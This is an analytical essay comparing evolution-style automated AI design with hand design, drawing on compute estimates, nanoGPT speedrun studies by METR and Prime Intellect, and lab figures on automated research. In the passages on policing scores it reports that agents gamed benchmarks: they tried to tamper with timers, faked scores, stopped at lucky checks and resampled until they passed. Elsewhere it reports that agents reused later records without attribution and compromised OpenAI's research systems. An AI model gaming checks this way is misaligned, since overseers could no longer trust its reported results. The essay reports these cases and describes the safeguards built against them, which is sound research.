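Both estimates cover only nervous systems. Sempere worries that a computer would have to simulate the surroundings as well. A commenter on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this might add little computation, because the learners could play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. If simulating the world took as much computation as simulating the brains, the total would only double. But that would allow just 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm's surroundings, and POET appears to have used far more computation on its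 hills than on its robots. Whether so little would be enough depends on how complex the world has to be, which is the question Shah raised.

### Evolution may have been lucky

Shulman and Bostrom explain that evolution's success on Earth doesn't make 10⁴¹ FLOP an upper limit, though people often treat it as one because evolution did the job with that much and engineers should need less. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces it. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had succeeded there, just as we do, so our existence does not by itself show that evolution usually succeeds.

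This affects the price directly. If one run of evolution costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, someone who keeps trying should expect to spend

*C*/*p*

If a simulated run of evolution has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing human-level intelligence, the expected computation rises from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP, and if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, nobody could ever do enough computation.

How worried to be depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should favour theories in proportion to how many observers they predict. Theories on which intelligence evolves easily predict far more observers, so the assumption strongly supports them. Shulman and Bostrom note that it does so almost before looking at any evidence, which some find objectionable. The main alternatives require looking at the history of life.

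Octopuses and crows both solve problems well, though the last ancestor that octopuses share with us was a very simple animal. Observers could have existed without clever octopuses, so the selection effect doesn't account for octopus intelligence. These animals therefore suggest that evolution can reach their level of intelligence fairly reliably. But only one lineage went on to produce science, and the evolution from that level to ours could still have been a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many particular ways in which intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve, but not the general possibility that it is.

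### Fourteen factors of ten

The largest known training run used far less computation than evolution did. Our World in Data, using a database from the research institute Epoch AI, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the largest, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. About half the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest, so a larger run may exist. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but this would narrow the gap by a factor of only about 1.4.

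Dividing 10⁴¹ by 9.4 × 10²⁶ gives about 10¹⁴, so the gap is fourteen factors of ten. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation behind leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 factors of ten. If the largest run grows *g*-fold a year and clever abstraction saves *s* factors of ten, the wait in years is

(14 − *s*)/log₁₀ *g*

The table gives the answer for three growth rates. The second is growth in the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. The third is growth in chips' computing power per dollar, which is the only gain a project with a fixed budget would get.

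| Yearly growth of the largest run | No saving | Five factors of ten saved | Ten factors of ten saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (trend since 2020) | 20 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 2.5 times (chip sales) | 35 years | 23 years | 10 years |
| 1.49 times (fixed budget) | 81 years | 52 years | 23 years |

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold for the first rate, which would change the 20-year figure to between 18 and 23 years. The larger doubt is whether growth that fast can last. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If a large run costs a billion dollars today, at that rate one in a little over nine years would cost more than the world's annual economic output.

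Growth may slow before then. About a third of it has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI's *Longest training run* suggests that runs may stop getting longer around 2027. The top laboratories have also grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that this can't continue once the laboratories have most of the chips, and that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars a year. The 2.5-fold row is therefore a more sensible guide to the long run, unless AI greatly speeds up chip production.

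The savings matter even more than the growth rate, and nobody knows how large they are. Shulman and Bostrom list good reasons to expect large ones. Evolution was not directed at intelligence and often selected against it, since a bigger brain uses energy and takes longer to mature. Much of its selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could avoid all this and choose environments that reward abstract reasoning over quick reflexes. But Shulman and Bostrom could say only that the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The largest figure would mean that somebody could have repeated evolution years ago, and the smallest would put it out of reach for decades on the chip-sales trend. Clune predicts that abstraction will save enough that an AI-GA won't need as much computation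 as evolution did, but he gives no figure.

Hand designers can also use every increase in computation along the way. If repeating evolution takes 10³⁶ FLOP after savings, they will already have had runs of 10²⁸, 10³⁰ and 10³⁴ FLOP. The evolutionary search reaches human level first only if all of those runs fall short. Cotra's estimates make this look unlikely. Her median estimates for a hand-designed neural network ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, a thousand to ten billion times less than for evolution. The range is wide mainly because she didn't know how long a learner would have to act before finding out how well it had done. Increasing that time from one second to one year multiplies the computation needed by about 30 million.

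Even those estimates now look high. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* explains that Cotra was estimating the compute needed for a model built with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and both have improved. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, praises much of her report but says its central forecast, the 2050s, is no longer plausible. The models of 2026 do original mathematics after training runs at least a thousand times smaller than her lowest median estimate. They may not be transformative in her sense, but the hand-designed route seems to be approaching that point with less compute than she expected, while nobody has measurably reduced the compute needed to repeat evolution.

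### Why an outer loop costs so much

Most of the computation in evolution comes from repeating lifetimes. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so thirty years of one person's life take about 10²⁴ FLOP. The computation that trained GPT-6 Astra would cover about a thousand such lives, while evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP would cover 10¹⁷. A single lifetime of learning is therefore affordable, but a search that needs a new lifetime for every design it tries quickly becomes unaffordable.

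If a search tests *N* designs at a cost of *c* each and then trains the winner at a cost of *C*, the total is

*N* · *c* + *C*

When each test is a full training run, *c* equals *C* and the search multiplies the total compute by *N* + 1. Real's team trained 20,000 small networks to find a good image classifier. Running 20,000 training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. That much compute is six years away even if the fivefold yearly growth continues, and by then a laboratory could use all of it to train one hand-designed model.

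According to the published Chinchilla constants, using a hundred times more computation halves the reducible part of a model's error. A project that searches for a better design by splitting its budget equally among a hundred training runs therefore has to find one good enough to make up for doubling that error. Some designs, such as the transformer, are that good, but most of the improvements that Gundlach's team measured were far smaller.

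Testing candidate designs at small scale greatly reduces the compute a search needs. If each test uses a thousandth of the compute of the final run, a thousand tests only double the total. But the best design at small scale may not be the best at large scale. Searching for a learning algorithm takes even more compute, because the search must train each candidate on many different tasks.

Clune accepts that the outer loop is wasteful but thinks it can be worth it. Evolution was very slow, but it produced people, who learn quickly. Similarly, an expensive search could find a learner that needs only a few examples of a new disease to recognise it, and its owners could then copy it as often as they liked. This is a good argument for paying a high price once, but it doesn't help a project that can't raise the money, or one whose rivals reach the same goal with a single large run.

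### Starting from a language model

Starting the search from a trained language model changes the cost, because somebody has already paid to train that model and the search doesn't have to rediscover vision, language or arithmetic.

A well-informed proposer also needs fewer tests. DeepMind's FunSearch needed millions of proposals, AlphaEvolve needed thousands, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve solved one problem with 150. These systems worked on different problems, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a well-informed proposer can cut *N* by several factors of ten. Several companies could now afford a thousand tests at 10²³ FLOP each, which would total 10²⁶ FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

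The model doesn't make each test much cheaper, though. Someone still has to train a new architecture to find out whether it is better, and a good suggestion takes as long to test as a poor one. Changes to the training tasks or to the software around a model cost less to test, because the search can apply them to an existing model. This may be partly why automation has gone furthest in those areas.

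Starting from a language model therefore removes the fourteen orders of magnitude as an obstacle, but it also removes Clune's strongest argument, that the generative route was certain to work because evolution had already taken it. Evolution never used a network trained on human writing to design a better one, so its success is not evidence that this method will work. That depends on how good such models are at research.

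## How much of AI research AI systems can now do

AI agents can now run experiments on language models for days without help. If they can also think of new designs, a search that starts from a language model could continue from where the model's human designers stopped. If they mostly tune and recombine what people have published, the generative route will still need people to supply ideas.

The best public evidence comes from a contest called the nanoGPT speedrun. People have competed in it since 2024, every winning change is public, and several groups have entered AI agents or tested them on it.

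### What people achieved in the speedrun

Contestants race to train a language model with 124 million weights on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Training must bring the model's error on unseen web text down to 3.28, which is equivalent to choosing each token from about 27 equally likely options. Contestants may change the architecture, optimiser, settings and low-level chip programs, and they build on the code that set the previous record.

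Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors to the contest set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In April 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified each record, with help from Claude, by where its idea came from and how hard the idea would have been to think of.

| Where the idea came from | Speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
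| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7 times | A faster library for computing attention |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0 times | A pattern of skip connections from an older kind of network |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 times | The Muon optimiser |

The three factors multiply to roughly the full 31-fold speed-up in training. METR also called a contribution shallow if it only changed a setting or switched to a new library, and moderate if it took some expertise to adapt. Shallow and moderate contributions together made training 21 times faster, and deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One shallow change, adopting a newly released library called FlexAttention, gave a 30% speed-up.

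So people also made most of their progress by tuning and recombining. A system that could only tune and recombine would still be very useful, but it would depend on others' inventions. In the first 20 records, contestants were mostly catching up with published research, and Muon was the only invention. Since then, a third of the records have come from inventions.

Muon sets the standard for what an AI researcher would have to match. Most of a network's weights sit in large matrices, and the gradients for a matrix tend to be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. An ordinary optimiser therefore moves the weights mainly along those few directions. Muon takes a running average of the gradients, *M*, and treats it as the product

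*M* = *U S V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* hold the directions and *S* holds a strength for each one. It replaces every strength with a number close to 1, so the weights move about equally in all the directions.

Finding *U* and *V* exactly would take too long. Muon instead shrinks *M* until no strength exceeds 1, then repeats a few matrix multiplications that turn each strength *x* into

*ax* + *bx*³ + *cx*⁵

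With *a* = 2, *b* = −1.5 and *c* = 0.5, a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one round and 0.999 after two. Even a strength of 0.1 gets close to 1 in five rounds.

Muon appeared in the contest's third record, and DeepSeek and Kimi later adopted versions of it for their much larger models.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Four different teams built these agents specifically for this kind of research. The agents improved how the chips share work and use memory, merged some steps in calculating the error, and adjusted the learning rate. One agent, Station, also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

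METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, and all of them were imported or adapted. As METR points out, this is only weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people. If a third of recent records are inventions, about one in five random samples of four records would include no inventions. Nobody has published how closely the human partners directed the agents or how many attempts failed.

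### Agents without human partners

METR then tested agents working on their own. In July 2026 it reported giving six models up to five days and $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on the 78th record. To estimate what the same progress would cost with human labour, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants and had a model estimate the work behind each record. METR settled on about 16 hours of labour, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

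Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran their programs again. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's rate, a person would need about 24 hours of work to match the 1.5% gain.

METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. If *G*(*x*) is the percentage gain from spending *x* dollars on the agent, the horizon is the value of *x* at which

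*G*(*x*) = *x*/2500

The horizon for Opus 4.8 was $3,300, and above that amount a person was the better investment. This figure depends heavily on the estimate of human effort. It would fall to $120 if people could gain 1% for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they would be less useful for other models. The best change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which it found by timing each step of training. The worst changes exploited the exact target, for instance by stopping at the first check that happened to reach 3.28.

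Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, has run larger tests on another version of the contest. Entrants to this version may change only the optimiser, the starting weights and related settings, and their score is the number of training steps they need to reach a target. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 training runs between them over two weeks. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating a human baseline of 2,990.

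But the agents could read other contestants' submissions and relied on them. After the researchers restarted Claude, it found Contra-Muon, a variation on Muon, in a public submission and made it an important part of its solution. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline. The agents also needed about 100 interventions, though most were only checks on what they were doing. Claude repeatedly declared itself finished and waited for instructions, losing about 22 hours this way in its first session.

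### The same ideas, tested better

For its next study, Prime Intellect removed access to the internet. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting more than a week. Each agent started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry claimed 2,600. If *s* is the number of steps in an agent's best recipe, the share of the gap it closed is

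(3290 − *s*)/(3290 − 2600)

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap closed | Agent's running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

The times differ because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. After 24 hours, Fable had closed about 41% of the gap and Opus 5 about 36%, so some of Fable's final lead came from running longer. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, or about 8 percentage points, after a day. Fable and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, number of experiments or amount of output.

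In the May study, GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps when it could read people's submissions. It also had much more time and computation in that study, so the difference isn't an exact measure of how much the submissions helped, but it is large enough to suggest that they helped a lot.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found much the same winning ideas, all similar to ones in the research literature. The models differed in how well they experimented, which mattered because most improvements in this contest are smaller than the random variation between runs.

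Before accepting a record, Prime Intellect required the average error of eight runs to be at least 0.00141 below the target, a margin that luck alone would produce about one time in a thousand. This implies that the error of a single run varies by about 0.0013. If an agent tries each of two recipes once, the difference between their errors will typically be off by about

0.0013 × √2 ≈ 0.0018

With eight runs of each, this falls to about 0.0006. An agent that trusts single runs will therefore throw away good ideas and keep useless ones. The weaker models did this often, and sometimes treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful form of normalisation because of bugs in its own code.

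The stronger models tested borderline ideas with three runs, and used eight only when the result looked promising. They also revisited old failures after the recipe had changed. Kimi K3 deleted two parts of an earlier record once a new normalisation had made them unnecessary. When changing one setting at a time stopped helping, Fable looked for pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. Interactions like these make systems hard for people to assemble by hand.

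Prime Intellect also found that in more than half of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the figure in its instructions, which was slightly too large. In 42 of them, the agent discovered that running the same recipe twice with the same random seed gives slightly different results on these chips, which the researchers had not mentioned. The seed affects the results much more than the chips do, so agents that knew both facts could compare two recipes on the same seed and detect smaller improvements without using more compute.

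This takes research skill, not just tuning. It is also the part of research that benefits most from patience and careful records, which agents can easily supply. The lack of new methods is harder to interpret. It surprised Prime Intellect, which could not tell whether the contest or the models were the cause. Its agents worked for days, whereas people had been competing for two years and had produced only one major new method, the Muon optimizer.

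Other evidence suggests that models can have new ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026) reports that models searching for better training recipes often proposed new algorithms as well as new settings. One such search cut the training time of a nanoGPT baseline from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. However, a baseline leaves much more room for improvement with known techniques than the latest record does, and two of the three models compared soon stopped improving.

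The 3-SAT result from October 2026 is stronger evidence, because an Anthropic model found the core of an algorithm that many experts thought impossible. A system that can do that could probably also invent an optimiser. But researchers can check a mathematical idea by proof, while they usually need noisy experiments to test an idea about training, and a good idea may look bad until someone has tuned the rest of the training setup. Novel ideas could therefore be harder to recognise in machine learning than in mathematics, even for a model that can produce them.

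### Recursive's records and the policing of scores

Recursive, the company Clune helped found, has had the most success with this kind of search. In June 2026 it announced that its automated system had beaten the best known results on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Previous best | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun, training time | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| NanoChat Autoresearch, error after five minutes of training on one chip | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
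| SOL-ExecBench, speed of 235 chip programs, where 1 is the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The speedrun improvement is about 2.8%. METR estimates that a person could have produced it in a little over a week of full-time work, at a cost of roughly $7,000. The gain is modest, but Recursive started from a record that people and agents had already improved many times.

The NanoChat result is more impressive, since the previous best came from dozens of people working with hundreds of agents. That solution needed about 1.3 times as much training as Recursive's system to reach the same quality. Recursive's system combined changes to the architecture, the optimiser, how the network retains information about recent tokens, and other parts. It also beat the community's best solution when it started again from a plain transformer with AdamW. Recursive acknowledges that the language models it used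 may already have learned many of the techniques, so the result shows that they can combine techniques competitively, but not that they invented them.

Before comparing results, Recursive had to remove some minor cheats from the community's best NanoChat solution. Its own system checks every apparent improvement for cheating and luck before building on it. When METR tested agents on the speedrun, they tried to tamper with the timer, fake the error score or start with an already trained model. METR moved the timer and scoring into files the agents could not edit. In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, some models kept adding samples until they passed the statistical test, so the August study fixed the number of samples at eight. Its monitor produced hundreds of reports on the new runs and found no cheating.

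Recursive chose these benchmarks partly because their checkers can be made hard to fool. Nobody could protect the score of a vaguer task, such as finding a promising research direction, by locking it in a file. So almost all the evidence on automated search comes from the kind of AI research where its results are easiest to trust.

### Choosing what to work on

AI agents can outdo experienced researchers when results can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, and found that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents arrived at those methods after many experiments, so the result doesn't show that they have better research instincts, but it suggests that a laboratory with a good benchmark and enough computation may not need them.

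Someone must still decide which projects should get that computation. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgment in *TASTE* (2026) by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match or beat that model's score about one time in 25. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November and found that two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

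With so few pairs, the scores could easily be several points off, and experts' preferences don't show which projects succeeded. But AI systems have improved rapidly at mathematics and coding without visibly improving on this test.

METR found a similar weakness in its November 2026 update on models' research abilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, although they kept improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers.

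Agents' failure to design tests matters because Wen, Qiu and colleagues identified test design as the new bottleneck in automated research. Agents are therefore weakest at the step where people most need help. If that continues, people will keep directing the research even after agents do most of it.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Laboratories use AI far more than the speedrun results suggest. According to The State of AI, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems before early 2025, but more than 80% in May 2026. By September the share had passed 90%, according to the company's securities filing, which Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

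Code is only part of research, and these figures don't show who decided what to write. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from this that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher achieves. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate. In August, Anthropic judged more cautiously that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

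Anthropic then tried to measure research directly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much AI contributes to building AI. Its scale runs from no AI involvement, through assistance and collaboration, to work that the AI "leads" from a high-level request under a person's supervision, and finally to work it does entirely by itself.

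By this standard, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

To calculate the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, messages and documents and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. If Claude overestimates its own usefulness, the index will be too high, but that bias is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 26% in six months.

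The index also measures who does the work, not who has the ideas. If a researcher thinks of a new optimiser and asks Claude to build and test it, Claude could lead the task without contributing to the central idea. Under the direction rule for deciding which route wins, a laboratory where Claude led every task could still be on the manual route.

### METR's view from inside

METR has since examined whether this help makes the models improve faster. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computation and staff.

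Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

| Estimate | Rate of improvement since October 2025, relative to before |
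|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR has two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Outsiders who see only public models will therefore tend to underestimate the change.

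The team is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If progress now runs at 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so the recent increase in AI's help would account for a little under two-fifths of current progress. That is a large contribution for a technology that was leading almost none of the work in February, but both the 1.9 and the 80% are uncertain guesses.

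According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. This fits the speedrun results. Models can greatly speed up research by writing code, running experiments and analysing results, but people still supply most of the important ideas.

Outsiders can't check how well it fits, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR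 found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research in July.

### From a small contest to a frontier model

Anyone can inspect the ideas in the speedrun, but its model is tiny. METR's assessment covers the development of some of the strongest models in the world, but the public can't see which ideas improved those models or who came up with them.

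Small contests can produce ideas that are useful in large models, and Muon is an example. DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has about 4,500 times as many weights as the speedrun's model. But Muon is one success among dozens of records, and many of the others exploit features of one small network. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements bring larger gains at larger scale, and a contest run at a single small size does not reward this.

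Speedrun attempts are also faster than frontier training runs. They take minutes, so agents can make thousands of them and repeat the promising ones eight times. A laboratory can't train a frontier model eight times to see whether a small change helped. It has to experiment on smaller models and decide which results to trust, and that takes judgment AI systems seem to lack.

The costs also suggest that agents currently use computation in place of insight. One contestant METR interviewed had spent about $3,000 on chips over 18 records and usually worked on a single chip. METR also heard in the interviews that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR's agents had 32 chips at a time and spent 70 to 90% of their budgets on experiments, for gains worth one or two human contributions. METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less, but doubts that it would have raised the final gain much.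 Needing fewer experiments is a much greater advantage at frontier scale, where each experiment takes far more computation.

Models can also seem more inventive than they are if they have already seen the solutions. When METR started some agents from a record set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements from the speedrun and named one. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to those in three later records without mentioning their source. METR left these runs out of its main results. A test of new ideas has to start from the latest record, where there are fewer easy gains and agents look much less impressive.

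The speedrun may understate what automation can do because it holds the task fixed, so an agent gets no credit for inventing a better training environment, which DeepSeek's agents already do. It therefore provides a lot of evidence about Clune's first two pillars, the architecture and the learning algorithm, but almost none about the third, the training environment.

METR now includes a cheaper version of the speedrun in its pre-release checks of new models, and used it on Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026). A better score on this test would show that a model had become a better experimenter. The clearest sign that AI systems can also supply the ideas would be if an agent invented a component like Muon on a small model and competing laboratories then chose it for their largest models.

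## Forecasts of when automated methods overtake manual ones

Forecasters have given many dates for human-level AI, and several have now predicted when AI research will be automated. No prominent forecaster seems to have predicted when machine-made designs will beat human ones, which is a separate question.

People often treat the three events as one, although they could happen in almost any order. A laboratory might automate its research and find that its agents mostly recombine human inventions, as agents have in the nanoGPT speedrun. A machine-made design can also beat hand-designed ones in one area, as DiscoRL did on Atari games in 2025, while AI remains unable to do most jobs. The order of the events matters more than their dates in determining which route reaches human-level AI first. If AI systems take over design before any system reaches human level, a machine will probably have chosen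 the design of the first system that does; otherwise, people will have designed it.

### Clune's predictions from 2019 to 2026

In his 2019 essay, Clune favoured AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs), largely because evolution had produced human intelligence and learned features had replaced hand-made ones, but he gave no date for either route. On the TalkRL podcast in March 2023, he stood by his December 2022 forecast of a 30% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. He defined AGI as AI that does half of the work people were paid for in 2023. If AGI had to be better than people at everything they do, he expected it later. He said that a few years earlier nobody had needed to define the term because the goal was so far off.

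Language models had also changed Clune's plan. TWIML AI's *Accelerating Intelligence with AI-Generating Algorithms with Jeff Clune* (2022), a podcast page from the week after ChatGPT's release, lists the original three pillars. By the following March he had added a fourth, pre-training on human data. He considered it optional, though an AI-GA without it would probably take much longer and might produce a mind less like ours.

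Clune told Chauhan that GPT alone would not be enough. He argued that a model trained only on what people already know is unlikely to produce a cure for cancer, so it would have to do science and run experiments. But he thought using GPT inside an AI-GA might make the approach succeed "maybe even decades" sooner. He called GPT's ability to learn from its prompt one of the great surprises of the approach, though he still expected a search to find better ways of learning.

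Chauhan pointed out that the largest models use about as much computation as anyone can afford, which seems to leave none for an outer loop around them. Clune agreed that nobody could run an architecture search in which every trial was a full GPT run, but he expected an automated system to work as human researchers do, by testing ideas on small networks, extrapolating with scaling laws and launching very few large runs. This was a substantial change from 2019, when he had expected an AI-GA to start from simple learners and rely on growing computation.

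In July 2026, Clune gave self-improving AI a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2028 and a 50% chance by mid-2031. His earlier 30% forecast isn't directly comparable because it was about how much paid work AI would do. He told Schlak that self-improving AI is now where image generation was a decade ago, shortly before the pictures became startlingly realistic. The comparison suggests that a technology can improve quickly once it works at all, but new architectures are harder to evaluate than pictures because testing each one takes a training run.

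So Clune has dated AGI and self-improving AI, but apparently not the point at which generated designs overtake hand-made ones.

### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

OpenAI set two targets for automated research on a livestream in October 2025. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected systems that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. The chief executive, Sam Altman, called the second a "true automated AI researcher", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

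On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern target by its own measurements. The intern works under human direction, and its tasks can include ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for each day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the staff.

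eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work the staff hand over, but not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI has met the target as it defined it, since interns need supervision too, but the company also assessed the result itself.

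The 2028 target will be just as hard to judge unless OpenAI says beforehand what would count as failure. The company describes the AI researcher it wants as working "under human supervision", so it could meet the target while people still choose which ideas to pursue. Under the direction rule, OpenAI would then still be on the manual route.

Safety problems could also delay the point when automated methods overtake manual ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after agents had compromised its research systems. Further restrictions in August cut the chips assigned to experiments on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so the restrictions redirected OpenAI's work much more than they reduced it.

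### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes probabilities for AI milestones. Under its definitions, an "automated coder" exists when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

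In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A median date is one that the forecaster thinks the milestone is equally likely to come before or after. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave these dates, on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

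| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

One of their methods is simple enough to check by hand. Let *u* be how many times faster engineers work with AI today, and *U* the speed-up at which an automated coder would exist. If *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

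*d* · log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle guesses were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5, which put the date about 21 months away, in May 2028. But nobody knows *u* well. When asked in April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR had measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downwards, and a value of 1.2 would push the date back to May 2029.

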